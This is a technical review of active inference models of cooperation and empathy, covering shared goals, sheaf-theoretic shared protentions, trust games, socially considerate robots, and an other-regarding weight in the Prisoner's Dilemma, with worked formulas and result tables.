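| Neither | Slow and inaccurate | Shared and private about equally | Baseline |
| Theory of mind | Settles faster than at baseline | Shared and private about equally | No apparent improvement |
| Goal alignment | Worse than with theory of mind | Mainly shared | Better |
| Both | Clearly better | Shared | Best |

Theory of mind helped the weak agent find a target, but the two agents still often pursued different ones. Goal alignment gave them the same target but did not help the weak agent work out where it was. With both, the weak agent could use its partner as a landmark and no longer had to guess which of two targets the partner was approaching.

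The weak agent's final beliefs were even more sharply peaked than the strong agent's. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect this is an artefact of the weak agent repeatedly drawing evidence from a partner that had already settled near the target. They also warn that too much theory of mind could lead an agent to fixate on an overconfident partner, although they did not test this with the four variants.

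The results show the effects of a shared goal more clearly than how agents come to share one. Kaufmann and colleagues write that alignment emerges from the agents' interactions and not from outside incentives. But the researchers chose the shared target themselves and set γ to 1. They compare this setting to partners exploring each other's targets and agreeing on the common one, a process the simulation leaves out. They expect that shared goals could emerge from interaction over a longer period, but leave this to future work. Some of the improvement in group performance also follows from the design, because the shared target is the one that serves the system's goal.

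Full alignment (γ = 1) is a drastic way to end a conflict of interests, because it removes both agents' private targets. Colleagues who agree to finish a report together may still want to get home by six, and a considerate partner will try to accommodate that. Neither agent can do this at γ = 1, because the other has no private target left to accommodate. Unlike the leader in the maze, the strong agent does not slow down or signal to its partner. It heads for the target, and the weak agent uses what it sees.

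### Protention and predicting as a group

Albarracin and colleagues' paper on shared protentions starts from Edmund Husserl's description of conscious experience. Husserl, the philosopher who founded phenomenology, argued that people never experience the present as an isolated instant. Someone listening to a familiar tune still has the last few notes in mind and already anticipates the next one. Husserl called this hold on the immediate past "retention" and the anticipation of the immediate future "protention". Protention is implicit, but the listener will notice at once if the pianist plays a wrong note.

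Albarracin and colleagues map these ideas onto the parts of a generative model. Observations correspond to raw sensation, and the probabilities that link states to observations and to later states correspond to background knowledge from experience. They compare preferences to what Husserl called fulfilment or frustration. Protentions belong with the implicit knowledge in the model's parameters, not with the agent's explicit moment-to-moment estimates. Members of a group share protentions when experience has given them similar implicit knowledge. For example, most people who see someone in a white coat near a hospital will assume that person is a doctor, even if they have never worn such a coat themselves.

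To describe a group formally, the paper first generalises the Markov blanket. In the usual models, an agent has one fixed list of possible actions and another of possible observations. But what people can observe depends on what they do, as anyone who closes their eyes will find. Albarracin and colleagues therefore describe an agent's boundary as a polynomial,

p = Σ y^p[i]

with one term for each action i. The exponent p[i] is the set of inputs the agent can receive after that action, and y is a placeholder. Consider an agent that can look at a thermometer, which reads warm or cold, or look away and receive a single blank input. Its polynomial is y² + y. The agent predicts three combined cases: looking and seeing warm, looking and seeing cold, and looking away. If every action came with the same possible inputs, the polynomial would reduce to an ordinary Markov blanket.

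A second agent of the same kind can be placed beside the first by multiplying the possibilities:

(y² + y) ⊗ (y² + y) = y⁴ + 2y² + y

The four terms cover the joint actions: both look (four possible pairs of inputs), only the first looks (two), only the second looks (two), and neither looks (one).

Each agent also needs to predict how the environment will respond. With one agent, there are two possible response rules: looking yields "warm", or looking yields "cold". With two agents, a rule has to specify what both would receive after every joint action, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 16 possible rules. Another polynomial, [p₁ ⊗ p₂, y], collects these rules. An agent with this interface predicts its own actions, its companion's actions and the environment's response to both. Researchers can nest the construction so that one agent predicts what another is predicting, and Albarracin and colleagues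 call it a starting point for a formal theory of mind.

However, nothing in the construction makes the agents' beliefs compatible. Two agents can both predict the whole group and still not share a protention, for example if one is certain that the thermometer will read warm and the other is certain that it will read cold.

### When local models fit together

Albarracin and colleagues turn to sheaf theory to describe compatibility. A sheaf assigns information to regions of a space in such a way that local pieces which agree on their overlaps combine into exactly one whole. For two regions U and V, with a piece of information a on U and b on V, the condition is:

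if a = b on U ∩ V, there is exactly one c on U ∪ V that matches a on U and b on V

(The paper's own formal definition is looser. It requires the pieces to agree on the overlap, whereas the standard condition states what follows when they do.)

For example, two agents might model the temperatures in a flat with a bedroom, a hall and a kitchen in a row. The first agent's model covers the bedroom and the hall, and the second's covers the hall and the kitchen. The first expects 18 °C in the bedroom and 20 °C in the hall an hour from now. The second expects 20 °C in the hall and 22 °C in the kitchen. They agree about the hall, so their models fit together into a single forecast of 18, 20 and 22 °C, which neither agent had on its own. If the second agent instead expects 16 °C in the hall, the hall is an obstruction, because no forecast for the whole flat can match both models.

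The paper applies this test to the agents' generative models. If the models glue together into a "sheaf of world models", the agents inhabit a shared universe and, given suitable models, share protentions. Otherwise, the agents disagree about something, and the mathematics can help locate the disagreement.

Because active inference agents work with probabilities, agreement on each overlap may not be enough to give them a shared model. Suppose three agents each cover two of the three rooms and give every room an even chance of being warm. The first is certain that the bedroom and hall will match, the second that the hall and kitchen will match, and the third that the kitchen and bedroom will differ. Any two agree about the one room they both cover, but no single model of the flat can fit all three. Albarracin and colleagues refer readers to existing tools for handling disagreement but do not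 work through a case.

Some of those tools also describe how agents could reach agreement. *Applied Sheaf Theory For Multi-agent Artificial Intelligence (Reinforcement Learning) Systems* (2025) gives the basic equation,

dx/dt = −Lx

where x contains the agents' states and L, the sheaf Laplacian, measures the mismatch between neighbours. Each agent keeps adjusting its state to reduce the mismatch. In the flat, expectations of 20 and 16 °C for the hall would both move to 18 °C. The bedroom and kitchen figures would stay as they were, because neighbours need to agree only on the part of their states that concerns them both, a feature that *Learning Multi-Agent Coordination via Sheaf-ADMM* (2026) uses to coordinate agents outside active inference. *A Sheaf Framework for Strategic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) builds on the same mathematics, in which one quantity, H⁰, represents perfect consensus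 and another, H¹, measures the obstructions to it.

Agents can agree and still be wrong, as in the echo chambers that Çatal and colleagues simulated. The hall may be 20 °C even if the agents all believe otherwise.

### The reviewers' questions

In the published reviews, the first reviewer liked the paper but found "no empirical investigation or evidence whatsoever", and doubted that the mathematics could apply to real social interaction. Albarracin and colleagues largely agreed about the lack of evidence, and added to their conclusion that the proposal "does not provide a specific testable model yet".

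The second reviewer of the paper by Albarracin and colleagues asked what "shared" meant, and whether two people in distant places who reach for a cookie at the same moment share a protention. The preprint allowed for this, because one of its senses of "shared" was matching protentions among agents who were not in contact. Another was a belief ascribed to the group itself. In the published version, Albarracin and colleagues drop both senses and describe common content that people acquire through experience and interaction. They also suggest that agents build one another's predictive models into their own. Two strangers reaching for cookies might meet the first of these published standards but would not meet the second, and the paper does not settle which one sharing requires.

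The same reviewer objected that a protention is not a goal, because people anticipate the next moment whether or not they are pursuing anything. Albarracin and colleagues replied that they should have called shared protentions a necessary condition for shared intentionality, the capacity to share beliefs, intentions and goals in order to coordinate. This claim is weaker than the one in the published abstract, which still describes formalising shared goals in terms of shared protentions.

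Two reviewers also wondered what category theory, the branch of mathematics behind the polynomials and sheaves, added to the argument. One suggested that existing hierarchical models could describe group dynamics equally well. Albarracin and colleagues conceded that the submitted version had explained poorly why the mathematics was needed. They argued that standard active inference concentrates on one agent and its environment, and cannot rigorously describe how the compatible beliefs of several agents produce a shared protention. The third reviewer remarked that it was hard to say much beyond "accept" because the journal issue was a tribute to Friston, one of the paper's co-authors.

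Later work has extended the theory more than it has tested it. *Structured Active Inference* (Smithe, 2024), a short paper by one of the co-authors, develops the ideas of interfaces that change, as when someone gets on a bicycle, and of agents that manage other agents. It describes work in progress and contains no simulation. *Two takeaways from ACT2Infer* (Libkind, 2024) presents another polynomial account of active inference, following a workshop on the subject. In engineering, *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (2025) proposes that devices on a network, such as a camera and a radio receiver, could combine their information as a sheaf of world models.

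The closest existing simulation seems to be *Social Reality Construction via Active Inference* (2026). Its agents communicate with their neighbours on a network, create new observations and selectively adopt those of others. Groups with common representations formed along the network's existing clusters. This is evidence that active inference agents can develop similar representations of the world through local contact. It does not test the sheaf construction, and no published simulation appears to have done so.

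### The same goal without concern for the partner

A guard and a prisoner who have kept the same routine for years can predict each other almost perfectly. Both expect the cell door to open at seven, and their models agree about the corridor outside. Albarracin and colleagues suggest that mutual predictability can be seen as a reduction in the group's joint free energy. By that measure, the guard and the prisoner are doing well, even though the prisoner wants to leave. The models the paper proposes to glue together contain hidden states, observations and transitions. Preferences belong to the separate system that selects each agent's actions, so two models can fit together perfectly even if the agents want opposite things.

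The agents in the maze have more in common, because both prefer to win and they can only win together. But if pressing the red button gave the follower an electric shock, the leader would still take the long way round to bring the follower to the button. The leader's possible outcomes are positive, neutral and negative, and depend only on where the two agents are. The shock would affect the leader's choice only if it made the follower less likely to come. Unlike the empathy model by Albarracin and colleagues, this model gives no weight to the partner's outcomes.

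A modeller could change the rules so that a trial counts as a win only if neither agent receives a shock. The leader would then protect the follower, because the follower's safety would be part of the goal. But two agents that want only to press the red button share their goal just as completely, so sharing a goal does not by itself lead one agent to protect the other.

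## Adding another's preferred states to one's own

If a shared goal does not make one agent protect another, a modeller can build that protection in directly. The agent estimates what its partner prefers and takes those preferences into account when it chooses what to do. It still minimises expected free energy, which now depends partly on the partner's outcomes. Researchers have tried versions of this in a trust game, with robots that share a space, and with a robot that passes a simulated person in a corridor. Each version needs an estimate of the partner's mind, and the easiest way for an agent to form one is to use its own mind as a model.

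### Two places to put the partner's preferences

The modeller can blend the partner's preferences into the agent's preference prior, C, or add the partner's expected free energy to the score of each plan. In the warm room, the agent gives warmth a preferred probability of 0.9 and its housemate gives it 0.3. Suppose the agent knows this and averages the two scores for each plan:

| Plan | Agent's score | Housemate's score | Average |
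|---|---|---|---|
| Heater off | 1.36 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Heater on | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

The agent still favours switching the heater on, because it prefers warmth more strongly than the housemate prefers cold. But at a precision of 1, the probability that it switches the heater on falls from 0.79 to 0.60.

The modeller could have produced exactly the same choices by changing the preference prior. With a perfect thermometer, and with q as the predicted outcomes,

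½D[q ‖ C₁] + ½D[q ‖ C₂] = D[q ‖ C*] + constant

where C* is proportional to √(C₁C₂). In this case C* is 0.66 for warm and 0.34 for cold. An agent that gives the housemate's comfort equal weight therefore acts just like a selfish agent with a milder taste for warmth. To tell them apart, someone would have to change the housemate. If the housemate moved out, the considerate agent would go back to preferring warmth at 0.9, and the selfish one would carry on as before.

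The blend is this simple only because both of them care about the same temperature. When two people meet in a corridor, each wants to reach the opposite end, so a considerate walker's model has to include the other person's position among its outcomes. The weights can also be unequal. Albarracin and colleagues make the partner's share an adjustable number, λ.

### Esteem in a trust game

In *A formal model of interpersonal inference*, Moutoussis, Trujillo-Barreto and colleagues (2014) put preferences about people into the preference prior. They wanted to model how beliefs about oneself and others shape a person's interactions, partly for use in psychiatry, where those beliefs can be badly distorted.

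They simulated a simplified trust game. In each round, an investor earns 20 units of play money and gives some of it to a trustee. The amount triples, and the trustee decides how much to send back. Each player can be generous (cooperate) or mean (defect). In the example payoffs, a generous investor hands over 16 units and a mean one hands over 4.

Each player also has an "esteem", a single number for how good that person is. Moutoussis and colleagues assume that good people are more likely to cooperate and that others are more likely to cooperate with them. The value V of an outcome to a player is

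V = βr + eˢ + eᵒ if that player cooperates

V = βr − eˢ − eᵒ if that player defects

where r is the money the player gets, β sets how much money matters, and eˢ and eᵒ are the esteem of the investor and the trustee. A softmax turns these values into a preference prior. The last two columns below show the investor's preferences for illustrative values that reproduce the rankings in the paper: β = 0.1, an esteem of 0.6 for a prosocial trustee and −0.2 for an antisocial one, and zero for the investor.

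| Investor / trustee | Investor gets | Trustee gets | Preference, prosocial trustee | Preference, antisocial trustee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates / cooperates | 26 | 26 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Cooperates / defects | 10 | 42 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Defects / cooperates | 21 | 7 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Defects / defects | 18 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The investor most prefers mutual cooperation with either trustee, though by a much wider margin with a prosocial one. With an antisocial trustee, its second choice is to defect while the trustee cooperates. With a prosocial trustee, its second choice is to cooperate and get only 10 units rather than defect and get 21. Moutoussis and colleagues describe the investor as forgiving towards prosocial partners only.

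The investor does not know whether the trustee is prosocial or antisocial, so it starts with even odds. It uses the trustee's values to predict how each kind would reply, and scores its own options by the divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes. It then updates its beliefs about the trustee for the next round. With the values in the table, an antisocial trustee defects on a cooperating investor with probability 0.88 and a prosocial one with probability 0.60, so one defection raises the probability that the trustee is antisocial only from 0.5 to 0.60. The investor also infers its own precision, which in this model is its confidence that its available plans can achieve what it wants. Most modellers fix precision in advance.

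In the simulation, the trustee was antisocial and considered only its immediate payoff. The investor slightly favoured cooperation at the outset, although it defected in the example round. It took about ten of the 32 rounds to become confident that the trustee was antisocial, and it cooperated less as its confidence grew. It still cooperated fairly often, even though the trustee was exploiting it. Precision jumped when the two players cooperated, which suggested that the trustee might be prosocial, but it mostly rose slowly as the investor learned the trustee's type. This was one illustrative sequence, and the researchers deliberately used weak preferences, which made the choices variable.

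Moutoussis and colleagues compare the investor's early leaning to giving someone the benefit of the doubt. They cite an experiment by Delgado, Frank and Phelps (2005) in which people entrusted more money to partners they believed to be of good character, even when this earned them nothing extra. The theory also predicts that people will revise their opinion of themselves more slowly than their opinion of a stranger, because they have far more evidence about themselves. The simulation did not test this, since it held the investor's self-esteem constant. As a next step, Moutoussis and colleagues propose fitting the model to people's choices and comparing it with rival models.

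The investor in this model probably does not care about the trustee. The esteem bonus rewards cooperating, whether or not it benefits the trustee. The investor uses the trustee's earnings only to predict what the trustee will do. If cooperating with a likeable trustee lost the trustee money, the bonus would be just as large. Moutoussis and colleagues acknowledge this and call the effect a "social Pavlovian bias", by analogy with the way a threat makes an animal passive whether or not passivity helps.

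They also mention a version much closer to concern, in which the investor values the two players' total earnings if it believes that the trustee is prosocial, and only its own earnings otherwise. They expect it to produce a very similar pattern of play. The payoffs explain this, since the players together earn 52 units whenever the investor cooperates and 28 whenever it defects, so cooperating always produces the larger total. A game in which cooperating harmed the trustee would distinguish an investor that likes to cooperate from one that wants the trustee to do well.

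### Robots that give way

Matsumura, Esaki and colleagues (2024) at Hitachi came closer to weighing what happens to the other agent. *Active Inference With Empathy Mechanism for Socially Behaved Artificial Agents* uses active inference to control mobile robots. As Albarracin and colleagues describe the method, the agent uses a generative model with the same structure as its own to simulate the other agent's perspective. It estimates the other's internal state and includes this estimate when it evaluates its plans, so it can choose a plan because that plan lowers the other's expected free energy. The implementation relies on navigation models, such as social-force models, which treat a moving body as if its goal attracted it and other bodies pushed it away.

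Esaki, Matsumura and colleagues (2025) describe one application of the team's approach in *e-person Architecture and Framework for Human-AI Co-adventure Relationship*. Four robots approach a crossing at the same time from different directions, and none knows which paths the others will take. Each robot plans its path by inferring how that path looks from the other robots' positions, so it can take into account the trouble it would cause by cutting across another's route.

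Matsumura and colleagues compared their empathic agent with one controlled by standard active inference. With two agents, the empathic one travelled 8.2 per cent further, but the other agent's journey was 13.7 per cent shorter and the margin between them was 25.8 per cent larger.

This is better evidence of regard for a partner than anything in the maze game, because the extra distance benefits someone else, whereas the leader in the maze took a longer route to improve its own chances of winning. The agent here may also benefit, since a wider margin reduces its own risk of collision. The comparison with standard active inference doesn't show how much of the improvement came from giving weight to the other's journey and how much from predicting it better. A useful third case would be an agent that has the same model of its partner but gives no weight to the partner's journey.

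Matsumura and colleagues also found that their agent behaved more socially among altruistic agents and less socially among selfish ones. The investor in the trust game likewise became less cooperative as it learned about the trustee. An agent that adjusts like this ought to be harder to exploit, but Albarracin and colleagues point out that the robot research did not examine exploitation or repeated games in which both players choose at the same time.

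Esaki and colleagues at Hitachi use the partner's expected free energy differently, in a public goods game where two players each decide whether to contribute resources and whether to penalise the other. The agent compares its own expected free energy with its estimate of the other player's, and acts to keep the two in balance. This aim is closer to fairness than to concern, because two players who are both doing badly can be in balance, and this rule alone would give neither a reason to help.

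### Compassion in a corridor

*Modeling Human Prediction and Robot Compassion for Passing Behavior* (Okada and Yanagisawa, 2022) studies what happens when an agent is considerate but wrong about what its partner wants. It simulates a robot and a person approaching each other head-on in a corridor. The simulated person is an active inference agent whose preferences the researchers chose.

Okada and Yanagisawa define compassion as understanding what the person would like to happen and adopting it as a motive alongside the robot's own goal. The simulated person wanted to walk straight ahead in one version, and to do so along a particular side of the corridor in another. The robot had no compassion, correct compassion, or mistaken compassion, in which it acted on a misunderstanding of the person's preference. They ran the simulation 50 times for each condition.

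They judged each encounter mainly by its effect on the simulated person. One measure was affective charge, which, as they use the term, is high when the person's surprise falls in the way the person expected. Another was fluency, based on how much the direction of travel changed. They also measured how much the probabilities of the available moves (straight on or to either side) shifted from moment to moment, and took large shifts as a sign of hesitation.

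Correct compassion made smooth encounters more likely and movement more fluent. In one example of a smooth encounter, affective charge stayed positive much of the time, and the move probabilities were steadier than in an awkward encounter with a robot that had no compassion. Mistaken compassion also reduced the person's surprise in some cases, compared with no compassion.

Acting on a false belief about what a person wants may still help them because, in a head-on encounter, almost any willingness to change course is useful. A robot that wrongly thinks the person wants to keep to the left-hand wall will leave that side free, and a person who only wants to walk straight on may find the way clearer than if the robot had held its course. The same error could do harm if it sent the robot to the side the person actually wanted. The finding therefore applies to particular mistakes in a particular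 corridor, and does not mean that good intentions generally make up for ignorance.

Okada and Yanagisawa's robot gave weight to the person's preferences in its own score, but it also did not use them to predict how the person would move. The planner that Pitliya and colleagues built used a partner's preferences only for prediction and gave them no weight in its own score. Okada and Yanagisawa identify their robot's limitation as the next thing to fix, since a robot that cannot predict which way someone will step may get in their way while trying to make room.

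Okada and Yanagisawa planned experiments to investigate whether people would feel the benefit. They considered having people walk past a real robot, and also having them watch an encounter from the outside, where the researchers could control exactly how smoothly it went. They noted that whether people took part or watched might affect how surprising they found the robot.

### Estimating the other from oneself

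The robots that run a second model with the same structure as their own follow simulation theory, a long-standing idea in psychology that people understand others by using their own minds to imagine being in the other person's position. The agent doesn't have to build the second model from scratch, because it already has a working model of something that perceives, prefers and plans. It can copy the structure of that model without copying the contents. For example, it can usually assume that its housemate has some preferred temperature, but it may be wrong to assume that this temperature is the same as its own.

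In *The Projective Consciousness Model*, Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues (2023) propose that conscious experience has the form of a three-dimensional space seen from a viewpoint, and that projective geometry, the mathematics of perspective, describes how that space changes when the viewpoint moves. In the model, an agent can shift its internal viewpoint to another's position and work out what would look attractive or informative from there. Preliminary simulations use this mechanism to model empathy and its effects on behaviour and emotion regulation. Rudrauf and colleagues have also applied the model to robots and virtual humans, and acknowledge that they sometimes needed ad hoc solutions to make simulations work.

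They draw on a distinction between judging whether another person can see an object and working out how it looks to them. Children show signs of the simpler ability at two and seem to develop the harder one fully at around five. Neither ability is enough to tell whether the other person likes what they see. A child may know how a plate of sprouts looks from across the table without knowing whether the person sitting there wants any.

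If the agent in the warm room fills that gap with its own preferences, it assigns the housemate the same scores as its own. Averaging the two sets of scores then leaves the probability of switching on the heater at 0.79, the same as if the agent had ignored the housemate. If the agent adds the scores instead, the difference between the plans doubles and the probability rises to 0.93, which is worse for the housemate, who prefers the cold, than being ignored.

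An agent can also project its opinion of itself onto others. In the trust game, the investor predicts the trustee's behaviour partly from what the trustee thinks of the investor, and it assumes that this opinion matches its own self-esteem. Moutoussis and colleagues defend this as a claim about people, since clinical psychologists find that people's beliefs about themselves correlate strongly with how they think others see them. The assumption did no harm in their simulation, where the investor's self-esteem was neutral. But an investor with an esteem of −0.6 would misjudge a prosocial trustee who has a neutral opinion of it. With the values used in the table above, this trustee would reward the investor's cooperation with probability 0.40, but the investor would estimate the probability at 0.17. Low self-esteem would also cancel the investor's own bonus for cooperating, so the investor might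 never find out that its estimate was wrong.

The obvious remedy is to learn the other's preferences, as the agent in the warm room did by watching its housemate open the window. If the agent weights its average of the scores by what it has learned, it switches on the heater with probability 0.70 before it has seen anything, 0.65 after the window opens once and 0.62 after it opens again. If it knew the other's preferences, the probability would be 0.60.

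Existing models do only part of this. Albarracin and colleagues have their agent infer how cooperative, reciprocal, consistent and empathic its partner is, but the agent gets what counts as a good outcome for the partner from the payoff matrix. Esaki and colleagues have dealt with differences in body, such as those between two robots that move objects together but have different reaches. They rank information in three levels by how hard it is to infer, and write that they have not yet addressed the deepest level, which includes purposes and values. One direction they suggest is for the agent to receive goals and values from others, such as a current partner.

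The agent can also learn only those preferences that its model can represent. The housemate may be opening the window because the room is stuffy. An agent that models only the housemate's preferred temperature cannot represent a wish for fresh air, so each time the window opens it becomes surer that the housemate likes the cold. It will then use the heater less for the housemate's sake, and a housemate who wanted a warm room with fresh air will get a colder one.

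## Weighting another's expected free energy in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the warm room, the agent lost at most some comfort by considering its housemate. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a harder test, because in any single round a player earns less by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the other player does. Albarracin and colleagues used it in their 2026 paper on empathy to study an agent that counts its partner's expected free energy alongside its own. They released the paper in February and revised it heavily in August, withdrawing one of its most striking conclusions.

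The agent scores each action by

G_social = (1 − λ)G_self + λG_other

G_self is the agent's own expected free energy for an action, and G_other is its estimate of how the partner would fare if the agent took that action. The other-regarding weight λ runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 0 the agent considers only G_self, at λ = 0.5 it weights both equally, and at λ = 1 it considers only G_other.

In this version of the game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

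### How the agent chooses a move

A round goes as follows:

1. The agent observes what both players did in the last round.
2. It revises its beliefs about what kind of player its partner is.
3. It predicts the partner's next move from those beliefs and from the history of the game.
4. It scores its available plans, using G_social plus a bonus for information about the partner.
5. It turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, draws a move, and plays it.

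For the second step, the agent uses a particle filter, which represents uncertainty as a set of specific guesses. Each guess describes a possible partner by four numbers: its inclination to cooperate, how strongly it reciprocates, how consistently it chooses, and its own λ. After each move by the partner, the agent multiplies the weight of each guess by the probability that such a partner would have made that move.

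Suppose the agent has only two guesses about how often its partner cooperates, 90 per cent of the time or 20 per cent, and gives them equal weight. If the partner defects, the weights become 0.11 and 0.89, and the predicted probability of cooperation in the next round falls from 0.55 to 0.28.

Early in a game, this prediction rests on very little evidence, so the agent blends it with a ready-made one based on the payoffs and the history:

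q = r q_learned + (1 − r) q_static

The reliability r rises as the weights concentrate on a few guesses, and the learned prediction then comes to dominate.

The information bonus is the expected information gain about the partner's traits, θ, from its next move:

G_epistemic = −E[D[p(θ | h′) ‖ p(θ | h)]]

where h is the history so far and h′ includes the next move. It can give an agent a reason to cooperate early on, to find out how the partner reacts. Its influence is limited, since one move with two possible values cannot provide more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information. In a single round, the bonus makes no difference at all if the agent expects to learn the same amount whichever move it plays.

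An agent can also plan several rounds ahead. With a horizon of H rounds, it has 2^H plans, or eight plans for three rounds. It uses the blended prediction for the first round. For later rounds, it has no new observations to learn from, so it applies the ready-made prediction to an imagined history.

### How much concern cooperation takes

We can work out the rule by hand for an agent that looks one round ahead, if we ignore the information bonus. Let p be the probability that the partner cooperates, and assume the agent's move does not affect p.

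| Agent's move | Agent's expected payoff | Partner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3p | 5 − 2p |
| Defect | 1 + 4p | 1 − p |

Cooperating costs the agent 1 + p and gives the partner an extra 4 − p. With the weights applied, the advantage of cooperating over defecting is

λ(4 − p) − (1 − λ)(1 + p) = 5λ − p − 1

The agent therefore prefers to cooperate when λ is greater than (1 + p)/5. This threshold rises from 0.2 against a partner who is certain to defect to 0.4 against one who is certain to cooperate. When λ is above 0.4, the agent prefers to cooperate whatever it expects its partner to do.

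Cooperating with a cooperator requires more concern for the partner than cooperating with a defector. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the defector's by 4, whereas cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the cooperator's by only 3. The rule depends on these gains and losses, not on whether the partner deserves the help.

With a precision of 4, the value in the paper's threshold analysis, the formula gives these probabilities of cooperating:

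| λ | Partner certain to defect | Partner certain to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | below 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | above 0.99 | 0.98 |

An agent with λ = 0.3 mostly cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators. When λ is between 0.2 and 0.4, the weighted payoffs turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken. At λ = 0.3, an agent values mutual cooperation at 3, defecting alone at 3.5, cooperating alone at 1.5 and mutual defection at 1. Two such agents each want to do the opposite of what they expect from the other, so they can fail to coordinate when both have moderate concern for each other. This may help explain why Albarracin and colleagues found more variable play near the boundary between cooperation and defection.

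The thresholds depend on the payoffs. With the payoffs that Demekas, Heins and Klein used (4, 3, 2 and 1), both thresholds are one third. An agent would therefore need as much concern to cooperate with a defector as with a cooperator, so the range that resembles Chicken would disappear.

### Where the figure of 0.451 comes from

When the two agents had the same λ, the probability that both cooperated rose steeply but smoothly as λ increased. Albarracin and colleagues calculate that the rise is steepest at λ* = 0.451, which is a different quantity from the break-even values of 0.2 and 0.4.

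If both agents cooperate independently with the same probability P, the probability of joint cooperation is P², which rises fastest as λ increases when P is two thirds. An agent cooperates two thirds of the time when the advantage of cooperating is ln 2 divided by the precision. At a precision of 4, this advantage is 0.17, so λ* is a little above the break-even value.

The result also depends on what the agents expect of each other. With the simple formula, the steepest point is at 0.23 if each agent is certain that the other will defect, at about 0.40 if each agent's expectation matches how often the other cooperates, and at 0.43 if each is certain that the other will cooperate.

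None of these is exactly 0.451. However, in the general formula in the February version, the predicted response can also depend on the agent's own move, and a small difference is enough to make λ* 0.451. This happens, for example, if the agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability 1 in response to defection but 0.89 in response to cooperation. It would be strange to expect this of most players, but a partner who follows the same rule is more willing to cooperate with a defector.

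In the February version, the steepest point was much lower, at about 0.24, which is roughly what the formula gives for agents that expect a purely self-interested partner. The cooperation rates in that version are also within a percentage point of the formula's values for a partner who is certain to defect, even at weights where the partners cooperated almost every time. The higher August figure is closer to what one would expect of agents that take a cooperative history into account.

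Albarracin and colleagues checked the August figure by simulating pairs with equal weights, a precision of 4 and no learning about the partner's traits. They ran 30 games at each value of λ. Using a statistic that detects where runs split between cooperation and its absence, they located the split at λ = 0.425 in games of 200 and 350 rounds, and at 0.450 in games of 500. The disturbance also shrank as the games got longer. They take this as a sign that the rise, though it looks abrupt on a graph, is a smooth crossover and not a true phase transition, such as water freezing.

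Even for these payoffs, the critical amount of empathy changes if one agent's weight stays fixed while the other's varies. An engineer who treated 0.451 as a safe setting for an artificial agent would therefore be assuming that its partner has the same setting.

### Prediction without concern

Albarracin and colleagues compared self-interested agents, agents that predicted their partner's behavior but gave its welfare no weight, and empathic agents that predicted their partner's behavior and gave weight to its welfare. Pairs of the second kind stayed in mutual defection, while empathic pairs settled into mutual cooperation. Both kinds inferred their partner's traits in the same way, so the difference came from λ, the weight on the partner's welfare. The researchers repeated the main analyses with new random seeds and got consistent results, and the code and raw results are public.

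For agents that look one round ahead, the formula already implies this outcome. With λ = 0, the advantage of cooperating is −(1 + p), which is negative for every possible p, so no prediction about the partner could make such an agent prefer to cooperate. The comparison does clearly show that the program keeps prediction and concern separate.

*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (2026) reports the same result in a food-sharing simulation that did not use active inference. The agent could observe its partner's distress, but it passed on food instead of eating it only when that distress also changed its own internal state.

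In the August revision, learning about the partner modestly increased cooperation near the boundary, but weakly empathic agents still mostly defected, even against a cooperative partner. In the February version, learning had reduced cooperation from 45.0 to 43.2 per cent at λ = 0.2 and from 87.0 to 85.6 per cent at λ = 0.3. The one-round formula supports a decrease, because discovering that a partner is cooperative raises p and makes defecting more tempting, so the August increase must have another source. The agent may have been learning that its partner reciprocated, or the information bonus may have encouraged it to try cooperating.

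Cooperation does not always require concern for the other player. Demekas, Heins and Klein simulated identical agents that learned to cooperate without it. A player can also cooperate out of self-interest if it sees that its partner will reciprocate cooperation and looks far enough ahead.

### When concern is not returned

An empathic agent with λ = 0.6 earned nearly 5 points less in each round than its self-interested partner, close to the largest gap the game allows.

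Albarracin and colleagues then paired an agent with λ = 0.6 with players that followed fixed strategies, for 100 rounds with ten random seeds. The agent could learn about its partner and looked one round ahead. It cooperated in 97 to 100 per cent of rounds, whatever its partner did. Against a player that always defected, it earned 0.00 per round and the defector earned 5.00.

The agent predicted nearly every defection and cooperated anyway. Its predictions had a Brier score of 0.001. This score is the average squared error of probability forecasts, so zero is perfect. Better information could not have protected the agent, because under the formula, at a precision of 4, it cooperates 98 per cent of the time with a partner it is certain will cooperate and more than 99 per cent of the time with one it is certain will defect. Recognising a defector therefore makes it slightly more likely to cooperate.

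At λ = 0.6, the agent values a round in which it gets nothing and its partner gets 5 at 0.6 × 5 = 3. It also values mutual cooperation at 3, and mutual defection at only 1, so by its own score it was not losing. With a larger λ, it would prefer being exploited to mutual cooperation. Its score has no term for fairness or for being cheated, though an outside observer may call the outcome exploitation because one player takes everything.

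Of the fixed strategies the researchers tried with the empathic agent, only tit-for-tat led to a good outcome for both players. A tit-for-tat player copies its partner's last move, so when the empathic agent cooperated steadily, it did too, and each averaged 2.98 points per round.

The same steadiness helps when both agents are empathic. The softmax makes agents choose the worse move now and then, so even cooperative pairs occasionally defect. Highly empathic pairs quickly returned to mutual cooperation after a defection, because it does not reduce an empathic agent's willingness to cooperate. In the February version, pairs with little empathy typically went on defecting. A more guarded agent would be harder to exploit, but it might also stop cooperating with a good partner after an accidental defection.

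### Planning further ahead

The conclusion about planning changed most between the two versions. In February, Albarracin and colleagues reported that agents that looked further ahead cooperated less. From this they argued that an AI that plans more capably might be harder to align unless its concern for others grew too.

The mutual cooperation rates below come from that version, for pairs with equal λ. The second column shows the formula's prediction for agents that look one round ahead, use a precision of 4, and expect their partner to defect.

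| λ | Formula, one round | Simulation, one round | Simulation, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| 0.2 | 0.250 | 0.255 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 | 0.776 | 0.782 | 0.597 |
| 0.4 | 0.964 | 0.970 | 0.788 |
| 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.886 |

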